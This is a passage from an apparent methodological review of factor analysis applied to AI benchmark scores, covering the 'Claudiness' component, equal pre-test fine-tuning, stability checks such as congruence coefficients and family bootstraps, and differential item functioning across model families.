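Developers also choose what to train for. A developer that wants to sell coding agents will collect data for many related tasks, so its models' scores on all the benchmarks for those tasks may rise together. This can happen without leaked test questions or any attempt to do well on particular benchmarks.

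### Claudiness

The component that Greg Burnham called "Claudiness" may reflect such a choice. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Burnham kept the best score on each benchmark for models tested at several reasoning settings, filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, and then ran a principal component analysis.

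The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest were consistent with noise.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
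| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so an analyst could just as well have named this one after OpenAI.

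Burnham thinks that Anthropic was deliberately making models that were good at working as agents. On this view, scores on agent benchmarks correlate because one company invested in all of those skills, and its models were less exceptional at advanced mathematics because it invested less there. Burnham treats this as slight evidence for a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately, over a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability improves everything. Both worlds could produce the same large first component, because even in a contingent world developers would work on many abilities to meet customer demand.

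The component could also reflect a real trade-off, if training a model to act as an agent makes it worse at mathematics or vision. The negative weights are not evidence of a trade-off, because the second component must have some negative weights to be uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are all positive. Krakauer's negative correlations arose for a similar reason. The two explanations could both be true if a trade-off exists and Anthropic and OpenAI chose different sides of it. Giving a Claude model more mathematics training and checking whether its agent scores fell would help to tell them apart.

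Filling in the missing scores may also have strengthened the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are likely to be other Claude models, so their scores would often be used to fill the gaps in its results.

### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't subtract the effect of that data from its scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed training every model on the same practice data before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

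They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. To compare newer and older models, they fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' lead for the same computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

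The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced the effect by training copies of the older models on this material. The copies then outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but this gap disappeared after both groups received further training.

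As in the worked example, models from several families gained on two quite different benchmarks. The results also suggest that newer models score higher partly because they are better prepared for tests.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers used 61 models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), none with more than about 14 billion parameters. For every combination of model and benchmark, they fine-tuned the model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples and then tested it on separate questions.

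They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, rose from an unusually low 0.23 to 0.74. Showing models five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker kind of preparation, raised the overall average only to 0.61.

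| | Tested directly | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance on the second component, all models | 13% | 7% |
| Variance on the first component, Qwen models | 74% | 93% |
| Variance on the first component, Yi models | 48% | 67% |
| Mean τ, models under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Mean τ, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
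| Mean τ, models of 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the score matrix after training as "essentially rank one", meaning a single number per model nearly determines all its scores. They suggest that the smaller components found in direct tests may reflect differences in exposure to the tasks. The share of variance outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%, which removed about half of the variance an analyst might have attributed to secondary skills.

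However, the remaining factor mostly reflects scale. The largest models have about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scores on the first component rise with pretraining computation. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size. After equal training, two benchmarks ranked only about 64% of pairs of 7 to 8 billion parameter models the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Scores for the Yi models, which all had similar amounts of pretraining, were also far from rank one. The results after equal training therefore don't show that a single skill separates models of the same scale.

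It also leaves open whether the secondary factors reported for the strongest models come from exposure. The 24 benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice and include no agent or vision tests, so a component like Claudiness could not have appeared. The experiment is also hard to repeat on some commercial models, because their providers don't let outsiders fine-tune them easily.

### Does equal training erase real differences?

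Giving every model the same training could also make benchmarks agree by teaching the weaker models what the stronger ones already knew. A model that had never learned mathematics might catch up during fine-tuning, which would remove a real difference in skill as well as the difference in exposure.

Very small models can differ before fine-tuning and still score about the same after it. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models of 16 million parameters on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Before fine-tuning, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ranged from 89 to 384. Fine-tuning did not preserve these differences. Even five models that started from random weights, with no pretraining, scored between 50.9 and 52.6, about the same as the pretrained ones.

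Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that their procedure didn't erase the main differences between models. They measured perplexity on texts published in 2025, after the release of every model they tested. Base models that predicted these texts better before fine-tuning mostly also ranked higher on benchmarks after equal fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78 between the two rankings. But this result concerns the dominant dimension, so we can infer little from it about whether the procedure would preserve differences in a narrower skill, such as unusually good arithmetic.

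Scores after equal training also depend on how well a model learns from that training. *No Second Run* (2026) calls this learning aptitude and describes it as the number of points a model gains for every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. Suppose one model starts at 40 points and gains 5 per tenfold increase, while another starts at 35 and gains 8. After two such increases, the second model leads by 51 to 50. Since Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models for every benchmark, a general difference in learning aptitude would raise the correlations throughout the battery, which is a shared method effect like those Campbell and Fiske described.

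Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried a form of preparation that gives the model much less new information. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train the model on a single question with a known answer. Then they had the model answer each of the benchmark's other questions many times and rewarded answers that matched its most common one. They did not use the true answers to these questions in the training.

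With this method, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions originally led by 27 points on average, but the gap almost disappeared after every model had the same preparation. A Llama base model's score on a set of competition problems rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary ability but the original test didn't measure it.

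Wang and Heckel attribute most of the narrowing of the gap to familiarity with the task. The base models may instead have caught up because reinforcement learning taught them some mathematics, and many of the fine-tuned versions had already had this kind of training. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept their advantage. Distillation can therefore produce gains that remain after models get equal practice, so a factor that reflects a common teacher may also reflect real skill.

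When Wang and Heckel used ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 practice examples, the same model's score on those competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the examples came from. An analyst using the method to study factors should check whether the same factors appear with different training data.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A correct answer doesn't show how a model learned it, but two models that often choose the same wrong answer probably have something else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tested whether models that respond similarly in ordinary conversation also tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity by compression, since two texts with shared patterns take up less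 space when compressed together than separately. To remove the effects of the texts' length and the characters they contain, the researchers repeated the measurement with the characters in random order and subtracted the similarity this predicted.

The researchers then measured how much more often than expected by chance each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of benchmarks. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer mistakes on all ten, after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). This modest relationship weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 when they used better measures of meaning.

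The result suggests that models share tendencies that affect many kinds of task. The researchers suspect that training data, architectures and methods have converged, possibly with some distillation between models, but did not test these causes. Part of the result could also arise because some of the models come from the same developer. Two models making the same mistakes on one benchmark isn't enough to make it correlate with another, because groups of similar models would have to do well or badly together on both.

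### Fresh questions and parallel versions

Another way to check for exposure is to test models on texts that none of them can have seen. Zhang and colleagues collected 2025 texts from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. They ranked the models, without any fine-tuning, by perplexity on each source, and the three rankings agreed at an average τ of 0.76. Leaked text can't explain this agreement, though model size can.

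Benchmarks can also add new questions regularly, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do. This makes leaks less likely, but models still benefit from practising the format, because having seen thousands of multiple-choice questions helps with new ones.

A parallel version of a benchmark tests the same skill with different questions. In the example at the start of this section, replacing just one of the two benchmarks with a parallel version that the corpus didn't help with would lower the correlation from 0.5 to zero. A correlation that came from a shared skill should remain after the same replacement.

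The parallel version has to change more than the wording. When Singh paraphrased the leaked tasks, exposed models kept a lead of 3.2 to 10.3 points. They kept a lead of 2.8 to 5.6 points when the structure of the data or code was changed too. The same secret still gave the right answer in every version, so we would expect some of the advantage to survive. New questions with new answers would be a stronger check, but may not be enough, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that soft leaks also helped with unseen questions from the same benchmark.

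Wang and Heckel compared GSM8K with GSM-plus-mini, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Even without equal training, models ranked similarly on these two benchmarks, but they did not rank similarly on GSM8K and the multiple-choice MathQA. This suggests that question format affected the rankings more than memory of particular problems did, so a useful parallel version of a benchmark should change the format too.

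Burnham proposes testing the general factor with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. If scores on it still rose and fell with the general factor, practice on familiar tasks would be a less likely explanation for the factor. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

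## Does the factor stay the same when the set of models changes?

A factor that describes AI models in general should reappear when different models are tested. Stability checks test this by changing which models are in the score matrix, estimating the factors again and comparing the loadings. A factor that doesn't reappear may have come from chance or from a few unusual models. But the most common checks are easy to pass, because related models appear in both of the sets being compared.

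### Five ways to change the models

The earlier example shows how much each check can detect. It has 96 models in six families of sixteen, with 80% of the variance between families, and family membership alone creates about three false factors.

The simplest check is to divide the models at random into two halves of 48 and analyse each half separately. This can expose a factor that comes from noise or from one or two odd models, since each model is in only one half. But it can't expose the false factors in the example, because each half gets about eight of the sixteen members of every family. The chance that all sixteen members of a given family land in the same half is below 1 in 30,000. Both halves estimate the same six family averages, and the two sets of estimates correlate at about 0.97, so the false factors will look nearly identical in the two halves.

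Each redraw in an ordinary bootstrap leaves out about 37% of the models, so the results show how much the loadings depend on individual models. But only about one redraw in 40 million would leave out all sixteen members of a given family.

In a bootstrap over whole families, a given family is missing from a third of the redraws, so a factor that depends on it will appear in some redraws and not in others. But a typical redraw contains only four of the six families, which makes the intervals rough. The method suits *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* better, because its 53 models came from 31 families.

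The choice of unit can greatly change the width of the interval. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study of how well language models propose research ideas, compared the two kinds of bootstrap on its test material and found that redrawing whole groups of related comparisons, instead of single ones, made intervals 11–27% wider. Kinship between models can widen intervals much more. In the earlier example of 60 models that counted as about nine independent ones, the correct interval would be 2.6 times as wide as the ordinary one.

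Leave-one-family-out refits remove each model family in turn and repeat the analysis on the rest. They are good at detecting a factor that depends on one developer. A component like Claudiness should change a great deal when Anthropic's models are removed. But when several families create the false factors together, removing one family changes them little. In the example, five families would remain, enough to support up to four false factors.

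The last check keeps one row per base model, which stops a base model with dozens of fine-tunes from dominating the correlations. In Zhu's data, this removed only a few rows but considerably changed the first factor's share of common variance. When most models are related, the check can leave too few rows. If each family in the example consisted of fine-tunes of one base model, only six rows would be left for twelve benchmarks.

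All the checks that use families depend on how a family is defined. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as two families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. That is reasonable for a study of how scores rise with model size, but a bootstrap that used the same labels would treat a model and its fine-tune as unrelated.

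*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* split the models by owner, which has a similar weakness. The split rules out the habits of individual owners as the reason the halves agree, but they could still agree because different owners fine-tune the same base models. To test for that, an analyst would have to split by base model.

### Measuring whether two factors match

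After changing the models, the analyst has two sets of loadings to compare. The usual measure is the congruence coefficient,

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²)

where x and y are a benchmark's loadings in the two analyses, and the sums run over all benchmarks. By convention, researchers treat two factors as equivalent if φ is at least 0.95.

This measure can be high even when the loadings have changed a lot. Suppose that four benchmarks have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one set of models, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in another. The order of the benchmarks is reversed, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of loadings is −1. But Σxy is 1.64 and both sums of squares are 1.74, so φ is 0.94, just short of equivalence. The two measures differ because φ doesn't subtract the average loading first, so it can be high simply because all the loadings are positive.

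A strong general factor will almost always pass the threshold. Haznitrama and colleagues found a factor on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76. If a second set of models also gave loadings between 0.76 and 1, φ could not be lower than 0.96, whichever benchmarks loaded highest. A high φ would then confirm that a general factor exists in both sets, but not that the same benchmarks measure it best in each.

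With several factors, φ can also be too low, because it depends on the rotation. In the earlier example with two mathematics and two reading benchmarks, the general factor from one rotation and the mathematics factor from another have a φ of only 0.81, although both come from the same data. Analysts therefore rotate one solution to match the other as closely as possible before calculating φ, a step called Procrustes alignment.

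Principal angles avoid the problem by comparing the whole spaces the factors span. The method finds the direction in one space that lies closest to a direction in the other and measures the angle between them. It then finds the next closest pair, at right angles to the first, and so on. If all the angles are zero, the two solutions differ only by a rotation. An angle of 90 degrees means one space contains a direction unrelated to anything in the other.

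For two single factors, φ is the cosine of the angle between them, so the 0.95 threshold corresponds to 18 degrees. Maimon and colleagues accept angles of up to 25 degrees, or a φ of 0.91, as strong similarity. Small angles between the spaces spanned by two sets of factors don't show that individual named factors are stable, because the axes can still rotate within the same space.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

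Procrustes alignment can create agreement. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for advice, notes that aligning six factors involves 15 adjustable quantities, which could hide real differences. For comparison, the researchers shuffled each column of the data separately, which destroyed the correlations between columns, and reran the whole analysis, including the alignment.

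Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a different shuffle. They had each of 37 language models answer four workplace questionnaires in the role of 100 particular Lithuanian employees. They then factor-analysed each model's answers and compared the loadings with those from 263 real employees. To estimate the congruence (φ) expected by chance, they randomly reassigned the loadings to different questions 500 times and matched the factors again each time. They counted a model's congruence as above chance if its unshuffled φ exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled values.

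| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ by chance | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 37 |

The work engagement questionnaire has the highest congruence (φ), but ten models did no better on it than chance allows. One of them had a φ of 0.856, above the 0.85 that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite as a conventional sign of identical structure. The evidence is much stronger for the work performance questionnaire, even though its φ is lower, because chance would produce only 0.365. All 30 models with a usable factor solution on that questionnaire had a φ above chance, and the other seven had no usable solution.

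Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance values to the search for the best match between factors. Positive loadings probably contribute too, since they stay positive when shuffled. This would explain why chance congruence is so low for the work performance questionnaire, which mixes good performance with counterproductive behaviour.

The rows in this study are simulated employees, so its figures can't serve as thresholds for capability factors. But the method would be easy to apply to benchmarks: an analyst would shuffle the benchmark names in one of the two tables of loadings, realign the factors and recalculate φ. For a general factor, this is a better test than shuffling the scores, because shuffled scores have no general factor and almost any general factor in the actual scores would have a higher φ. Neither shuffle accounts for kinship between models, so a factor created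 by differences between model families could pass both tests.

### Maimon and colleagues' eight factors

Maimon and colleagues tested their eight factors by removing a random 30% of the models, by removing one benchmark at a time, and by changing the number of factors.

Removing models changed the factors little. In five runs, each leaving out a different random 30% of the 60 models, every factor reappeared at an angle of less than 14 degrees from the original. This is a mild test, because the 42 models in each run were also in the full set used for comparison. Even a factor that came largely from noise in those models' scores would tend to reappear.

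The test also can't show whether the factors depend on differences between families of related models. The 60 models come from 24 families, and Maimon and colleagues chose which models to remove at random, without keeping families together. A family of three would be removed completely in only about 2% of runs. The result does show that the factors don't depend on a few individual models.

Removing a single benchmark turned the factors by at most 2.4 degrees, but changing the number of factors had a much larger effect. With six or seven factors, the angles to the eight-factor solution were 43 to 60 degrees. With nine or ten, the original eight turned by up to 26 degrees and the extra factors pointed in new directions.

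Maimon and colleagues conclude that eight is the right number of factors, because solutions with fewer factors merge or lose skills. But a factor that merges two of the original eight would still lie within the space those eight span, so merging alone shouldn't produce large principal angles. Either the remaining factors changed as well, or the angles compare factors one by one.

Principal components also barely changed when Maimon and colleagues removed models or benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the method's focus on overall variance and don't count it in the components' favour. The same caution should apply to the stability of their own factors, since these tests should count equally for both methods.

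A harder test used a second score matrix, from a public leaderboard for text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings. The models were divided into five parts, and the factors from each part were compared with the factors from the other 80% of the models. Of the six factors, the first three were stable, but the fifth and sixth differed by more than 70 degrees between the two groups.

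The sixth factor had passed a comparison with random data, the idea behind parallel analysis, even though few tasks loaded on it noticeably. So a factor can explain more variance than expected by chance and still not reappear in other models. Some of the disagreement may arise because the 20% groups are small, which makes their factors noisy. Maimon and colleagues did not run this test on the 60 language models, so the eight factors may look more stable than the embedding factors partly because the test used on them was easier. Here too, they report no step to keep model families together.

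### A questionnaire for language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applies several of these checks to one dataset. The paper covers how models describe themselves, not what they can do, but the checks work the same way.

Contreras asked 25 models from 17 developers how strongly they agreed with 240 statements about their own behaviour, such as giving more background than a user asked for. Each model responded to every statement 30 times. A factor analysis produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

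Between the first 15 runs and the last 15, φ was at least 0.957 for every factor. Both halves include all 25 models, so this shows that the models answer consistently when asked again, but it can't show whether the factors would reappear in other models. The figure may also be slightly too high, because Contreras chose five factors partly for how well they replicated, after parallel analysis had suggested 19.

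The 15 runs in each half gave 375 rows of data from only 25 models, which is extreme pseudo-replication. Contreras weighted each row by 1/15 so that every model counted once. Contreras also averaged each model's answers into a single row and again found the same factors, with φ of at least 0.990. This check uses the same 25 models, so it only rules out variation between runs as the source of the factors, though Contreras regards it as the best safeguard against factors that fit only these models.

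The leave-one-family-out refits are the best test of whether the factors stay the same when the models change. Contreras removed one developer's models at a time and aligned each of the 17 refits with the full solution. All five factors kept a congruence (φ) above 0.95 in 11 refits, and each of those 11 refits left out only one model. These are the four refits with the lowest congruence.

| Developer removed | Models removed | Least stable factor | φ | Largest principal angle |
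|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | Verbosity | 0.61 | 62° |
| Anthropic | 3 | Guardedness | 0.81 | 45° |
| Google | 3 | Boldness | 0.84 | 52° |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | Boldness | 0.87 | 54° |

In seven of Contreras's 17 refits, the largest principal angle was above Maimon and colleagues' limit of 25 degrees, even though each refit kept at least 21 of the 25 models. Removing a single model, the only one from Moonshot AI, turned part of the factor space by 54 degrees. Each angle is calculated from the smallest canonical correlation that Contreras reports for that refit, which is the angle's cosine.

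The weak result for verbosity may be due to one model more than to OpenAI's models as a group. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as far less wordy than any other model did, at 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and it accounts for about 58% of the variance in the verbosity scores. Removing only that model would show whether the other three OpenAI models also affect the result.

Contreras also counted how many of the 100 statements kept for the final questionnaire stayed on their original factor. At least 90 did in every refit, including the one without OpenAI. The angles show that parts of the structure still moved a long way, so this count alone would overstate its stability. Contreras accepts that the five factors may depend on this particular set of models.

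### When every family shares the artefact

A factor that passes all these checks may still not be a skill. If shared training data or differences in size create the factor, and every family contains the same mix of models, the factor will appear in random halves of the models, in each family separately, and in most selections of one model per base model.

Sha and Zhao found that the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subpopulations, including Llama models, Qwen models and groups of similarly sized models. The lowest correlation, 0.88, was among models with at least 30 billion parameters. A correlation that high is hard to explain by size alone, since this group excludes small models. But models in every group could have been trained on the same kinds of exam question, and changing the group would not reveal that.

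Contreras's results seem to include an artefact of this kind. Besides the 240 statements, the questionnaire had 60 scenarios in which models chose between four responses. Both formats were meant to cover the same traits, but the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. Much of what the statements measured consistently was therefore specific to their format, which was the same for every model.

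The factors were also only weakly related to behaviour. Contreras had 151 people rate the models' answers to ordinary requests, and these ratings correlated with the models' self-descriptions at only 0.09 on average. Guardedness had a φ of 0.968 between the two sets of runs, but it correlated at −0.14 with how guarded people judged the models to be.

Verbosity, the factor that changed most when a family was removed, had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.40. With only 25 models, the interval is wide (−0.18 to 0.70), so the correlation may be due to chance. An unstable factor can still reflect a real difference between models. If only one company trained its models to work as agents, a factor for that skill would disappear when that company's models were removed, even though the skill was real.

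## Do benchmarks measure the same thing in different model families?

The same factor can appear in every model family even when the same benchmark score reflects more ability in one family than in another. Measurement invariance rules this out. It has several levels, and each level permits more comparisons between families than the one before.

### Levels of measurement invariance

To compare families, analysts give each one its own version of the common-factor model. For an AI model in family g,

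x = ν_g + Λ_g f + ε

where x lists its benchmark scores, f its positions on the factors, Λ_g the family's loadings, and ν_g the family's intercepts. An intercept is the average score that the family's models would get on a benchmark if they stood at zero on every factor.

| Level | What the families share | What an analyst can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks load on which factor | Whether the same kinds of factor exist |
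| Metric | Also the sizes of the loadings | Gaps between models within each family |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Models from different families |

Suppose coding scores follow 50 + 10f in family A and 50 + 5f in family B, where f is a model's ability on the factor. Coding loads on the factor in both families, but a 10-point gap corresponds to one unit of ability in A and two in B. If B's scores follow 58 + 10f instead, the loadings are equal and a 10-point gap corresponds to the same difference in ability in both families. But a score of 58 then corresponds to an ability of 0.8 in A and 0 in B, so a leaderboard that ranks the two families together would favour B.

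*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, published in 1993 by the psychometrician William Meredith. It requires models with the same position on the factor to have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to, so the scores must also be equally noisy in each group.

### Differential item functioning

When invariance fails for a particular question or benchmark, psychologists call it differential item functioning, or DIF. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) defines it as a difference in how groups respond to an item when their members have the same level of the ability being measured. A model family that scores higher on mathematics benchmarks only because it is better at mathematics does not show DIF.

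Suppose that two models from different families are equally good at mathematics, but one family has practised writing its final answer in the form that the scoring program expects. In the notation of item response theory, the log-odds of a correct answer are

aθ + d + δ

where θ and a are again ability and sharpness, d is how easy the item is, and δ is the practised family's advantage. If δ is 0.8, a question that the unpractised model gets right 50% of the time is one that the practised model gets right 69% of the time. This is uniform DIF, because δ is the same at every ability. If the practice mainly helped weak models, a would differ between the families as well, and the DIF would be non-uniform.

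Models with similar total scores can still differ greatly on individual tasks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models whose BBH totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at putting adjectives in the right order, and the other at logical deduction about three objects. This may reflect a real difference in skills rather than DIF, but an analysis that allows for only one ability would treat a real second skill as DIF.

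### Telling ability from DIF

Scores alone can't separate a family's ability from its advantage on particular benchmarks. If every model in one family is given a higher ability, θ, and that family's advantage, δ, is lowered on every benchmark to match, the predicted scores stay the same. Analysts therefore need an anchor, a benchmark they assume works the same way in both families.

A wrong anchor can reverse the conclusion. In an example from Wallin and Huang, applied here to benchmarks, one model family has an unfair advantage on two of the five.

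| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Benchmark 5 | Family's lead in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values of δ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Benchmark 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows predict the same scores. With the wrong anchor, the family looks more able than it is, and the three fair benchmarks look biased against it.

Without a trusted anchor, an analyst can assume that most benchmarks are fair and choose the solution with the smallest total DIF. This sets the median δ to zero, which gives the right answer here. But if the true values were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the same rule would overestimate the family's ability by 0.6 and make the two fair benchmarks look biased. That could easily happen with a set of multiple-choice benchmarks if one family had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

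These tests also need many models in every family. A correlation of 0.7 estimated from 20 independent models has a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.87, so the test could miss quite different loadings in two families. Twenty fine-tunes of one base model provide even less information. With only two families, an analyst who finds DIF can't tell whether it reflects one developer's habits or a weakness that would affect many families. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, called the use of these methods across model families "still nascent".

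### A test on five families

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks. To avoid mistaking extra skills for DIF, the researchers first predicted every answer from the question's easiness and the model's position on 8 to 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark. They counted deviations from these predictions as DIF only when a family's models shared them. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same.

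The overall rankings barely changed when models were scored on only the low-DIF half of the questions, those whose relative difficulty varies least between families. Among pairs of models from different families, 2.5% to 4.2% swapped places. But when two such models were within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark, they swapped 31% to 47% of the time on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves of the questions. On the fifth, WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the low-DIF half caused no more swaps than a random half.

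DIF between families therefore seems too small to create a strong general factor on its own, though it could determine which of two similar models has the higher factor score. Part of the effect isn't specific to families, because near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than with random halves. No family gained on every benchmark, and the researchers found no type of content that explained which questions had DIF.

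### Factor spaces of different base models

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues asked whether the factors differ between base models in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025). They used the Open LLM Leaderboard's 4,576 models and six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and MMLU-Pro. Across all models, the first three principal components account for 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance.

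They identified the base model of 3,360 entries and repeated the analysis separately for the models derived from each of the eight most common base models. They then compared the spaces spanned by each group's first three components, using a distance based on the angles between the spaces, where 0 means they are identical. The spaces for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B are all within 0.03 of each other. Those for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B are 0.23 to 0.36 away from those five.

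These groups don't match the companies that made the models. Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B nearly coincide, while Qwen2.5-0.5B is far from the larger Qwen2.5 models. Jin and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 base models and found a second cluster, in which Mistral-7B, two Gemma models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B are all within 0.08 of one another.

The distances may exaggerate the differences. If distance is one minus the average cosine of the three angles, two spaces that share two directions and differ completely in the third are 0.33 apart. The third direction is often weak. It accounts for about 2% of the variance among Gemma-2-9B's derivatives and 6% among Qwen2.5-0.5B's, where the fourth accounts for 5%. Noise could easily change which direction comes third. The outlying base models may therefore share the main dimensions with the rest.

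Jin and colleagues also hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B's derivatives and estimated them from the remaining scores, using either those derivatives alone or the whole leaderboard. In one version, they kept three benchmarks complete and hid half of the scores on the other three. Using only the derivatives gave a smaller average error for 19 of the 20 possible choices of complete benchmarks. With IFEval, BBH and GPQA complete, for example, the average error was 7.0 points using the derivatives alone and 12.4 using the whole leaderboard.

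The advantage almost disappeared whenever IFEval and MATH were both complete, so it came mainly from predicting those two. The leaderboard as a whole is therefore a poor guide to these derivatives' IFEval and MATH scores. This result doesn't show whether the derivatives differ in their loadings or only in their average scores.

### From differences between base models to a causal order

Jin and colleagues then tried to work out how the factors affect one another. They assumed that

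x = Gz and z = A_k z + e_k

where z holds the three capabilities and G is a table of loadings that every base model shares, which amounts to metric invariance. A_k holds the effects of the capabilities on one another among the derivatives of base model k, and e_k holds independent influences, one for each capability. The capabilities have an order, and each can be affected only by those before it.

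The method first looks for weighted sums of benchmark scores that are statistically independent of one another, treating each base model separately. These sums estimate the influences in e_k, but it is not yet known which sum corresponds to which capability.

The method finds the order in which capabilities affect one another by comparing base models. No other capability affects the first, so the weighted sum that recovers its influence must have the same weights in every base model, apart from scale. The sum for the second capability also includes some of the first, in an amount that can vary between base models. Once the method removes that part, the remaining weights must again be the same in every base model. The method tries every way of matching the sums across base models and keeps the one that violates these conditions least. If the effects between capabilities were equally strong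 in every base model, all the sums would have the same weights across base models, and any order would fit.

In the best fit, general problem solving came first, then instruction following, then mathematics. If that order is right, fine-tuning that improves instruction following should also improve mathematics scores. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on instruction following, MATH scores rose by 5 and 3 points for two Qwen2.5 models but did not rise for Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B.

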